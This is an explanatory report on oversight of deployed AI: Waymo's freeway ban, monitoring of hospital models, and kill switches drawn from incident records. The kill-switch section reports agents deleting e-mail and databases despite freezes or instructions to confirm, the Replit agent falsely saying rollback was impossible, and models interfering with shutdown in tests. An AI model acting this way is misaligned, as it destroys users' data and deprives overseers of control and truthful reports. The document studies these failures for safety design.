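On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, where workers could have been in their path. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports a separate incident in which a car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called the repeated entries into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety".

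Technopolis News adds that the problem had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May. Waymo complied and also suspended freeway rides elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered these rides, including Phoenix and Miami. Waymo's cars kept operating on city streets.

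Remote assistance and safe stopping usually start when the software recognises a problem, so mistaking a closed lane for an open one would trigger neither. The repeated incursions suggest this kind of error, though the cars may instead have recognised the closures and responded badly. Either way, the last fallback was a regulator's order to keep the cars off one type of road. The order let the rest of the service continue, but it came after days or months of incidents, so it could protect only people who might have encountered the cars later.

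### Crash rates and what they leave out

These failures occurred in a fleet with a good overall crash record. In September 2026, Waymo estimated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have been over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). Waymo puts the reduction at 82% (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). The two figures imply roughly 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

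The result depends on how Waymo estimated the human rate, and Loupia advises caution about the method. However, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the same conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that over about 50 million miles, the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, versus 4.06 for human drivers.

This is some of the best evidence about outcomes for any AI system in everyday use, but it measures the whole system. Nobody has separated the effect of remote assistance or safe stopping from that of good sensors and careful driving. An average over all roads can also hide a danger in freeway work zones, and injury crash counts don't include cases where a robotaxi delays an ambulance during a power cut.

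### Human fallback or a safe stop

The record gives strong reasons not to rely on a driver's attention as the only protection against a sudden failure. Uber's safety driver, hundreds of Tesla drivers and two Ford drivers had working controls and either didn't use them or used them too late. Driver takeover may still prevent many crashes that nobody counts, so it is worth keeping as an additional safeguard. But the car should brake in an emergency without waiting for the driver to react.

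The evidence for automatic safe stopping is more indirect. Waymo's results show that cars can operate without a driver taking over and still crash less often than human drivers do. They don't prove that safe stopping is the reason, and comparing them with Tesla's crashes wouldn't either, because the two companies' cars differ in much more than their fallback. Where a car stops also matters. A car that simply halts on a freeway has not reached a safe state, since the three people who died in the Ford crashes were the drivers of vehicles standing in a travel lane.

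Remote workers seem best suited to questions that can wait, such as how to get around a blocked street. If no answer comes in time, the car needs a safe action it can take on its own.

Human fallback may work better in settings where people have more time to respond than a driver does at 100 km/h. A nurse who receives a doubtful risk score often has minutes to examine the patient, and an office agent can wait all afternoon for permission to make a payment. But a nurse can't see a mistake in a risk score by looking at the screen, whereas a driver who looks up can see the obstacle.

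Many systems also have no safe state comparable to a parked car. A parked robotaxi inconveniences its passenger but is unlikely to hurt anyone. But if the hospital's deterioration tool stops, patients continue to deteriorate. An agent that stops halfway through transferring medical records may leave some of them in neither the old system nor the new one. Its designers would have to define a safe stopping point for each task, perhaps by keeping the old records until the transfer is complete.

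A similar overload to the one in San Francisco, however, could easily happen elsewhere. A hospital might assign two nurses to review an AI tool's uncertain cases because there are normally five an hour. If the laboratory's computer fails and every patient's results go missing, the tool could send the nurses hundreds of cases at once. The hospital should test that situation in advance and decide which patients the nurses would see first.

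## Field studies in hospitals: continuous validation of deployed models

A hospital's predictive model can get worse for months without anyone noticing, because some patients deteriorate every day whether or not the model works. Continuous validation should reveal this kind of failure, and most American hospitals that use predictive models report doing some of it. But there is much less evidence that routine checks have caught faults and led to repairs, or that patients have benefited.

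### The validation loop

For the hospital's deterioration tool, the loop has seven steps:

1. The hospital chooses what to measure. It might track the share of alerts that are correct and the share of deteriorating patients the tool misses, which describe outputs, and unexpected deaths on the wards, which are outcomes.
2. Staff collect the true results, which researchers call labels, from patients' records or from clinicians who review the charts.
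3. Software compares the results with the accepted level, which the hospital set in its acceptance test.
4. If the results fall below a limit, the software alerts a named person.
5. That person looks for the cause.
6. The hospital or the supplier repairs the data, recalibrates the model, retrains it or withdraws it.
7. They repeat the acceptance tests before bringing a changed tool back into use.

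Recalibration changes the risk figures but keeps the model's ranking of patients. If only 20% of patients with a score of 40% deteriorate, for example, recalibration brings that score down towards 20%. Retraining fits the model to newer data, so it can also change the ranking.

*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends finding the precise cause of a decline in performance before choosing a remedy. If a laboratory starts reporting a blood test in the wrong units, for example, retraining the model on the new figures might restore its accuracy, but only until someone corrects the units. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and for a stop, and a plan for returning to the previous version if an update goes wrong. Lu and colleagues quote an interviewee who wanted software to show trends, so that a team could see when a measure was approaching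 its limit.

### How far results have to fall

Suppose a group of hospitals accepts the tool when 30% of its alerts are correct, and the tool produces 1,000 alerts a month. Even if nothing changes, the monthly figure will go up and down by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of these movements. A common rule is to raise an alarm when a result is more than three standard errors below the accepted level. If p is the accepted share and n the number of alerts, then:

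limit = p − 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here the standard error is 1.45 percentage points and the limit is about 25.7%, so a month at 24% triggers an alarm. By chance alone, a month would fall below the limit about once in 740 months.

Smaller declines take longer to detect. If the true share of correct alerts fell to 27%, the chance of an alarm would be about 17% each month, so the hospitals would wait about six months on average. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart can detect a decline sooner because it adds up the shortfalls from successive months. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes several projects that have used such charts to monitor AI.

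The same rule is much less likely to detect a decline in a small group. If patients who need an interpreter account for 50 alerts a month, the alarm sounds only when the share of correct alerts falls below a limit of about 10.6%. Even if that share halved to 15%, the alarm would sound in only about one month in five. Pooling a year's 600 alerts would raise the limit to 24.4%, but a bad tool might then go undetected in this group for a year.

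Checking only the share of alerts that are correct can also miss an obvious failure. If the tool went from 300 correct alerts out of 1,000 to 150 out of 500, the share would still be 30%, but the tool would find half as many deteriorating patients. The hospitals therefore also need to track missed patients and the number of alerts.

### Changed patients and changed relationships

Drift in inputs means that the data going into the model change, as they might when a hospital admits more older patients or buys a new scanner. Drift in the link between inputs and outcomes means that the same data now indicate a different risk. If a new treatment makes an infection less dangerous, patients are less likely to deteriorate than last year's patients with the same blood results.

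Software can detect many input changes on the same day by comparing new data with old. To detect a change in the link between inputs and outcomes, it also needs data on what happened to the patients. Both kinds of change can occur together. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* gives the example of new diagnosis codes during the coronavirus pandemic. The mix of codes and the relationships between them changed, so models trained on older codes performed worse from 2020 onwards.

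An alarm can also sound when the model is working as well as before. In the report's first example, 50 of 1,000 patients deteriorated, and the tool raised 40 correct alerts and 80 false ones. Suppose only 35 of 1,000 patients deteriorate the following month, and the tool still catches 80% of them and wrongly flags the same share of the others. It will raise 28 correct alerts and about 81 false ones, so the share of correct alerts falls from 33% to 26%. The hospital might want to raise the alert threshold to save nurses' time, but the model doesn't need retraining.

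*Validation is not enough* reports that declining performance was more consistently associated with changes in workflow than with changes in the patient population. Poor calibration was an early sign of trouble, which is a good reason to check the risk scores themselves. A model can keep ranking patients correctly while all its scores become too high, and a fixed threshold will then produce too many alerts.

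It is unclear how often clinical models decline. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites an analysis by Vela and colleagues that found some decline in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but cautions that the combinations came from many fields and don't give a rate for pathology tools. Some clinical models seem fairly stable. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 model whose performance was mediocre but roughly constant over 19 weeks.

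### Late labels and prevented events

Labels often arrive late. If the hospital counts deaths within 30 days, it can't finish judging November's alerts until the end of December. For a model that predicts cancer, the wait could be years. *Validation is not enough* suggests checking calibration periodically with partial or delayed outcomes. That is better than waiting for all the outcomes, but the earliest labels may come from unusual patients, such as those who deteriorate fastest.

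Some predictions never get a label to check them against. If an AI reports chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist, nobody reads those images or notices what it missed. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of them.

Successful treatment can make a useful alert tool look inaccurate. Suppose that 300 of a month's 1,000 alerts concern patients who would deteriorate without help, and nurses prevent 70 of these deteriorations. The records then show only 230 correct alerts, or 23%, and the 70 alerts that helped patients look like false alarms. If the model were retrained on these records, it would learn that patients like those 70 are at low risk. It might stop flagging them, and nurses might then treat them too late.

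Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Researchers often identify sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders. If the patient also shows signs of organ damage, researchers count the case as sepsis, and the alert looks correct even if there was no infection.

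A hospital can avoid some of this by running the model silently before launch, with nobody seeing its alerts. After launch, it could withhold a random share of alerts to get a fair comparison, but that would be hard to justify for a tool that staff believe saves lives. A reasonable compromise is to have clinicians review a sample of alerts and judge whether each patient needed attention at the time.

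### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model, which calculated a score every 15 minutes. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays.

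The researchers used the AUC to measure how well the model ranked patients. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, the group it could have helped most.

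Epic had reported better results. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The label chosen in step 2 of the loop can therefore decide whether a model passes.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems between 2023 and 2025. The first version ran silently for comparison. At each site, the researchers set each model's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

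| | First version, 2021 study | First version, 2026 study | Second version, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flagged cases that were sepsis | 12% | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy could have been inflated, because doctors saw its alerts and may have ordered cultures and antibiotics in response. They found that the recorded rate of sepsis hadn't changed since the second version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small.

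Hospitals that adopt the new model still need to test it locally. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a completed blood count, so the study excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. These patients need another form of screening, regardless of the published AUC.

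The fairness audit was more encouraging. Performance varied with each group's underlying rate of sepsis, and the researchers found no major sign that age, sex, race or ethnicity independently affected it.

The results look less impressive when judged by the work the alerts create for nurses. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but didn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

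The study is strong evidence that the model's outputs improved. It wasn't designed to measure deaths or other outcomes, so it can't show that the better model saved lives.

### Faults and repairs

The sepsis model is the clearest case here of a fault that led to a repair. Outside researchers found that the first version performed poorly, Epic redesigned it, and hospitals confirmed the improvement on their own patients. However, the published evidence of the fault came from research projects, not routine monitoring. Organisations were also slow to switch. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 were still using the first version in August 2025, compared with 95 using the second.

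Cases where routine monitoring caught a fault are much harder to find. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists and other experts. Most of those who worked with AI could describe a model that had failed, but people had nearly always discovered the failure by chance or through an improvised check. One computer scientist recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher noticed the data made no sense. That system may not have used AI, but bad laboratory results could cause errors in any model that used them.

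One interviewee described a nearly complete validation loop. The team calculated drift, allowed for seasonal and weekly patterns, and set thresholds. When results crossed a threshold, the team tried retraining the model or changing the thresholds, and built a better model if necessary. The interviewee didn't describe a specific fault that this process had fixed. Another hospital had decided to check its models once a year because it had done no checks five years earlier.

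*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* draws on experience with Control Tower, a model the Mayo Clinic has used since 2018. It notes that choosing a monitoring algorithm is only one part of maintaining a model and that published accounts seldom describe the practical problems. *FAMOS*, itself a computer simulation, likewise finds only a few recent reports of monitoring in operation. Hospitals may be fixing more faults than they publish, since routine repairs make dull papers and hospitals may keep embarrassing repairs private.

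Owens and colleagues suggest that hospitals may avoid monitoring models because they could escape liability for harm they never knew about. They also found that often nobody was responsible for maintenance. They recruited interviewees through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals, so the study can't be used to estimate how common these problems are.

### How many hospitals check their models

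Most American evidence comes from an annual survey of hospitals. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' responses for 2023, as summarised in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025). About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those that did, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias. According to MedTech Dive, they used their own data for these evaluations.

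Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, use the same survey but separate hospitals that checked most or all of their models from those that checked only some:

| Type of check | 2023, at least some models | 2023, most or all | 2024, at least some models | 2024, most or all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
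| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

Nong's figures are very close to the "most or all" column for 2023. The claim that fewer than half of hospitals checked for bias therefore probably understates how many did, since nearly three quarters seem to have checked at least one model. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* similarly reports that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored models after launch in 2024, which almost certainly leaves out hospitals that monitored only some of their models. It adds that most of the hospitals that did monitor lacked continuous drift detection.

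The survey may also overstate how much hospitals monitor their models. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024, and a single check after launch could count as monitoring. The survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology, yet 18% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital monitored its models.

Three quarters of hospitals said that several groups or people were accountable for evaluation. Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where separate teams check the same risk. But the interviews suggest that each group may assume another is watching. A hospital can guard against this by naming the person who receives each alarm.

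Newer surveys show AI use spreading faster than evidence about its oversight. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was writing clinical notes from recorded conversations. The paper doesn't report how many hospitals check these notes. Hospitals can check a risk score against a later death or transfer, but someone has to compare a note with the recording to find what it left out.

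Hospitals appear more likely to check AI models before launch than afterwards. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports that 92% of health systems in a small survey tested outside suppliers' AI before using it. Only 44% had a dedicated testing environment, and there was no strong agreement on how to measure success. The same page promotes a testing platform that UPMC developed. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) similarly reports that launch reviews are well organised but that it is less clear who checks a tool eighteen months later.

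### The FDA and pre-approved updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI products that count as medical devices. A manufacturer that wants to update a model can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will make them, including the retraining process. *PRIME 2.0* explains that the manufacturer can then update the model without submitting a new application each time. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them in December 2024.

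For the deterioration tool, such a plan might allow the supplier to retrain the model every year on data from recent patients, if the new version catches at least 75% of deteriorating patients on every ward. If it fails that test, the old version stays in use. The plan wouldn't cover a new purpose, such as predicting which patients can go home.

Even when a deployed model is easy to repair, somebody has to notice that it needs repair. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on what manufacturers should tell it about AI-enabled devices before they go on sale. Once the devices are on sale, the agency relies partly on reports of malfunctions and injuries. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* calls such reports insufficient, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices. A gradual loss of accuracy may be especially easy to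 overlook, since one missed diagnosis doesn't prove that the model has changed.

*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models included plans for surveillance after release. Some manufacturers may monitor their products without a formal plan, so the share of models being monitored could be higher. The FDA's rules don't cover many of the models in the hospital surveys, such as those that schedule appointments or handle billing. Hospitals have to do much of the checking themselves, both for these models and for local differences in any model's performance.

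### The cost of checking

If a clinician needs five minutes to label each alert, labelling all 1,000 would take 83 hours a month. Labelling a random 200 would take about 17 hours, but the alarm limit would drop from 25.7% to 20.3%, so a month at 24% would no longer raise an alarm. Hospitals can save money by taking some labels directly from their records, provided that clinicians occasionally check them.

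Small hospitals have the least to spend. Advisory Board (2025) summarises a market-research survey of 182 hospital leaders, who planned to spend a median of 4.2% of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance and safety. The median was 6.8% at large health systems and 2.3% at small hospitals. Small hospitals also have fewer patients, so they take longer to detect the same decline in a model's performance. Pooling results across hospitals that use the same model would help with both problems, although the pooled average could hide a failure at one hospital.

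Too many alarms are also a problem. Suppose a hospital tracks 10 measures in each of 5 patient groups, or 50 figures a month. With an alarm limit of three standard errors, it can expect about one false alarm a year. A limit of two detects real declines sooner but raises that number to about 14. Hospitals that use AI reported about nine uses on average in 2025. If each use needed the same checks, a hospital with nine would get about 7 false alarms a year with the three-error limit and more than 120 with the two-error limit, and staff might well start to ignore them.

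Monitoring individual cases has a similar drawback. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a system that tells a radiologist when to be less confident in another model's output. Unnecessary warnings could add to the radiologist's mental workload and reduce trust in the AI. A sensible approach for hospitals would be to monitor a few serious harms closely and review the rest less often.

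### Autonomy on a dashboard

Lu and colleagues rated continuous validation as highly relevant to all eight of Australia's ethics principles. The only drawback they listed was that it is difficult to use for ethical risks that are hard to measure. This is a major limitation because several of the principles involve such risks.

To assess respect for autonomy, for example, the hospital could count how many patients knew that a tool was assessing them, how many asked for a decision without it, and how often doctors departed from its advice. These numbers would be useful but ambiguous. If no patient asks for a decision without the tool, they may all be content with it, or nobody may have told them they could ask. A doctor who never departs from the advice may agree with it or may feel unable to refuse.

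Alarms on figures such as the share of informed patients could do harm if managers began to treat the figure as the goal. Staff could reach a target of 95% by adding a sentence to the admission form, even if few people read it. The hospital could also interview a few patients and nurses every quarter, ask whether they had felt able to disagree with the tool, and make a named manager responsible for responding to their answers.

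## Incident records: when a kill switch stops harm

Continuous validation can take months to reveal that a model's performance has declined. A kill switch is for faults that do damage within minutes, such as a trading program that floods the market with orders or an agent that deletes files. Incident records suggest that people rarely use a built-in switch to halt a harmful AI system. Sometimes they notice the damage only after it is over, and sometimes they watch it happen but have no rule for when to disconnect the system.

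### What a kill switch has to settle

Suppose the hospital's office agent starts sending test results to the wrong patients. The hospital should have settled six questions before it gave the agent this job:

| Question | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| What does the switch halt? | The agent's access to the messaging system first, then the agent's program |
| Who may use it? | Anyone on duty |
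| On what signal? | One plausible report of a misdirected result, or an automatic alarm |
| What is the safe state? | No new messages leave, and staff send urgent results themselves |
| What happens to actions under way? | The messaging system holds unsent messages until somebody has checked them |
| How does operation resume? | A named manager restarts the agent after staff have found the cause and repeated the acceptance tests |

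It matters which part of an agent staff halt, and Perez describes what each halt leaves running. If the model stops producing output, the program around it may still carry out earlier instructions. If staff cut off one tool, the program may retry or find another route. If they shut down the program's server, the program can start again elsewhere. Cutting the power doesn't recall messages already sent, and it may destroy logs that investigators need. Withdrawing the agent's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it use other systems) is a good first step because it works whatever the model produces, but staff have to know every credential the agent holds.

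Anyone on duty can use the hospital's switch because a needless stop only delays some messages. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can release toxic gas. California's refinery rules therefore let any employee recommend a shutdown but leave the order to the qualified operator in charge. Letting anyone trigger a stop also invites misuse. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018.

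People may also need a reminder that the switch is there. After the fatal escalator accident in Massachusetts, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to press the stop button. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, somebody pressed it within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but the contrast with the fatal accident, when nobody pressed the button for twenty minutes, is encouraging.

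The signal strength needed to justify a stop depends on what a mistaken stop costs. If an hour's pause costs the hospital $500 in staff time and a real fault would cost $20,000, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 2.5%, so staff who wait until they are sure will usually wait too long.

The safe state also has to last. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few hand brakes to hold it on their own. The train stayed in place only while a running locomotive supplied its air brakes. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

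Requiring corrections before a restart, as aviation does, is a better model than setting a fixed deadline. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 without setting a return date, and each aircraft could fly again only after its operator had completed specified corrections. A hospital that restarts its agent the next morning without such corrections may see the same fault again.

### A switch outside the system

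In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta AI, had to run to a computer to stop an agent, OpenClaw, from deleting her e-mail. She had told it to confirm before acting. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), it lost that instruction during context compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working. A screenshot reposted by Willison shows Yue trying to stop the agent through its chat, but it carried on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that it stopped only when Yue ended all the processes on the computer hosting it.

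A chat message telling a model to stop is just another input, and the model may not act on it. Ending the process doesn't depend on how the model responds. In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the model should not have access to the switch.

An agent can also obey a stop command too readily. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. Software outside the agent therefore has to check who is giving the command as well as carry it out. That software also needs protection. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that attackers had built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers.

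With an external switch, the command may never arrive, a problem that worried CSIRO's drone engineer. Designers can deal with this by making the system stop when it loses the signal. The 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway required a driver who ran over a warning detonator to stop and, if no further signal followed, to treat the silence as a danger signal. Safety equipment in many chemical plants similarly moves the process to a safe state if it loses power or its signal.

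The hospital's messaging system could accept the office agent's messages only while a separate monitoring program renews the agent's permission every 30 seconds. If the monitor crashed or lost its connection, an agent sending 40 messages a minute could send at most 20 more. However, a network fault would also stop a healthy agent. That is acceptable for routine messages but riskier for the hospital's deterioration tool, which would at least have to show nurses that it was off.

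### Four hundred actions in ten minutes

The number of actions a faulty agent takes before it halts is:

actions = actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to act)

Suppose the hospital's agent sends 40 messages a minute. Staff need 6 minutes to notice the fault, 3 to decide to stop the agent and 1 to use the switch. The agent sends 40 × 10 = 400 messages before it stops. Some improvements reduce that number far more than others:

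| Change | Messages before the halt |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| The switch works instantly | 360 |
| Staff can act without waiting for a decision | 280 |
| Staff notice after 1 minute | 200 |
| The agent can send only 5 messages a minute | 50 |
| Software halts the agent after 10 messages whose recipient doesn't match the patient's record | 10, if every message is wrong |

A faster switch would help least because pressing it was never the slow part. Limiting messages to 5 a minute looks much better, but it might delay discovery, since fewer patients would receive a wrong result and complain. The automatic check doesn't have that weakness, although it catches only the faults its designers thought of.

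The formula also leaves out messages already in a queue. If the agent has passed another 100 to a messaging system that doesn't hold them, the total is 500. Perez recommends a delay before some actions become final. If the messaging system held every message for 15 minutes, staff could cancel all 400. The hospital would have to exempt urgent results, because delaying them could be more dangerous than a mistake.

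The formula also does not measure harm. If one message in 20 went to the wrong person, 400 messages would cause 20 disclosures, but an agent can delete a whole database with one action.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Actions come much faster in stock trading. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost control of its router, the software that sent its orders to the market. The router contained no AI, but stopping it posed the same problems as stopping an AI system. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

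Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require anyone to check.

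On the eighth server, the flag therefore activated Power Peg, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and should have stopped once these had filled the original order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, without testing Power Peg again, so the server now sent orders continuously. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

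Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring tool raised no automatic alarms, didn't display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

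Staff saw a problem at the opening, so they probably spent most of the 45 minutes working out what it was, while the router stayed connected to the market. One attempted repair made matters worse, because removing the new code from the seven servers that had it caused them to run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. If staff had disconnected the router before investigating, they could have limited the loss without understanding the fault.

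An automatic limit could have stopped the orders even sooner. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent orders. At that morning's average pace, the firm passed $2 million in about a second. Even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. Knight evidently knew how to build such a control, because it automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

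The main trading rule predated Knight's failure. The SEC adopted this market access rule in November 2010, and it required brokers to block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight reviewed its compliance, but its reviewers mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

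In 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it released new code, controlled its order routers and responded to incidents, and whether firm-wide limits automatically blocked orders before they reached the market. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers to examine their own controls, and its points from the case included halting a system in response to its own aberrant behaviour. These requirements are sensible, but knowing whether they reduced harm would require comparing how often, and for how long, brokers' systems ran out of control before and after.

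### The Replit deletion: stopping and reversal

Knight's staff had time to stop the router, but Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had no chance to intervene when an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted his live database in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts.

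Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented changes to live systems. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) adds that he had told the agent not to change code without permission. But the freeze was an instruction to the agent, which evidently still had the access it needed to delete the data. In the screenshots described by SFist (2025), the agent wrote that it had "panicked". That is poor evidence of the cause, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be plausible but unreliable.

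A kill switch could have prevented further damage once Lemkin noticed the deletion, but it couldn't have restored the deleted records. That required a rollback, which returns the application to an earlier saved state. According to AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent made another false claim when it told Lemkin that a rollback would be impossible. The software engineer Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's introductory guide, as quoted by The Stack, already stated that a rollback included database changes. Lemkin almost didn't try this working safeguard because he asked the agent that had caused the damage whether it could be repaired.

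Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and improve its rollback feature. Both changes are more useful for this kind of accident than a faster kill switch, because separation should prevent an agent working on a test version from reaching real data, and a better rollback should help when prevention fails.

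Rollback discards every change made after the saved state, including correct ones. A hospital that restored its booking system to the version from an hour earlier would lose the genuine bookings made in that hour.

A later accident shows that the means of undoing harm can fail along with the means of preventing it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single command to the company's cloud provider deleted both and caused a 30-hour outage. The provider asked for no confirmation and stored the backups on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The data were eventually recoverable, as The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent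 “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* notes. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a human overseer to realistically intervene. A backup that the agent couldn't reach would have made the deletion much less serious.

### What stopped the systems in 1,213 incidents

Individual cases can't show how often anything halts a harmful AI system. Perez looked for a broader answer in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. After Perez excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained:

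| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A company or other private organisation withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency or executive ordered a halt | 58 |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A built-in technical stop worked in real time | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in 80% of incidents. Institutions stopped it in 209 (87%) of the 241 incidents with a stop. Built-in stops, the category closest to a kill switch, accounted for 13%.

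Uber's suspension of testing after the fatal crash in Tempe counts as a stop, though it came too late to save the victim. The distinction between a stop and no stop is hard to apply consistently. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child in a California shopping mall, and the mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez's data list that incident as having no stop because the harm was already complete.

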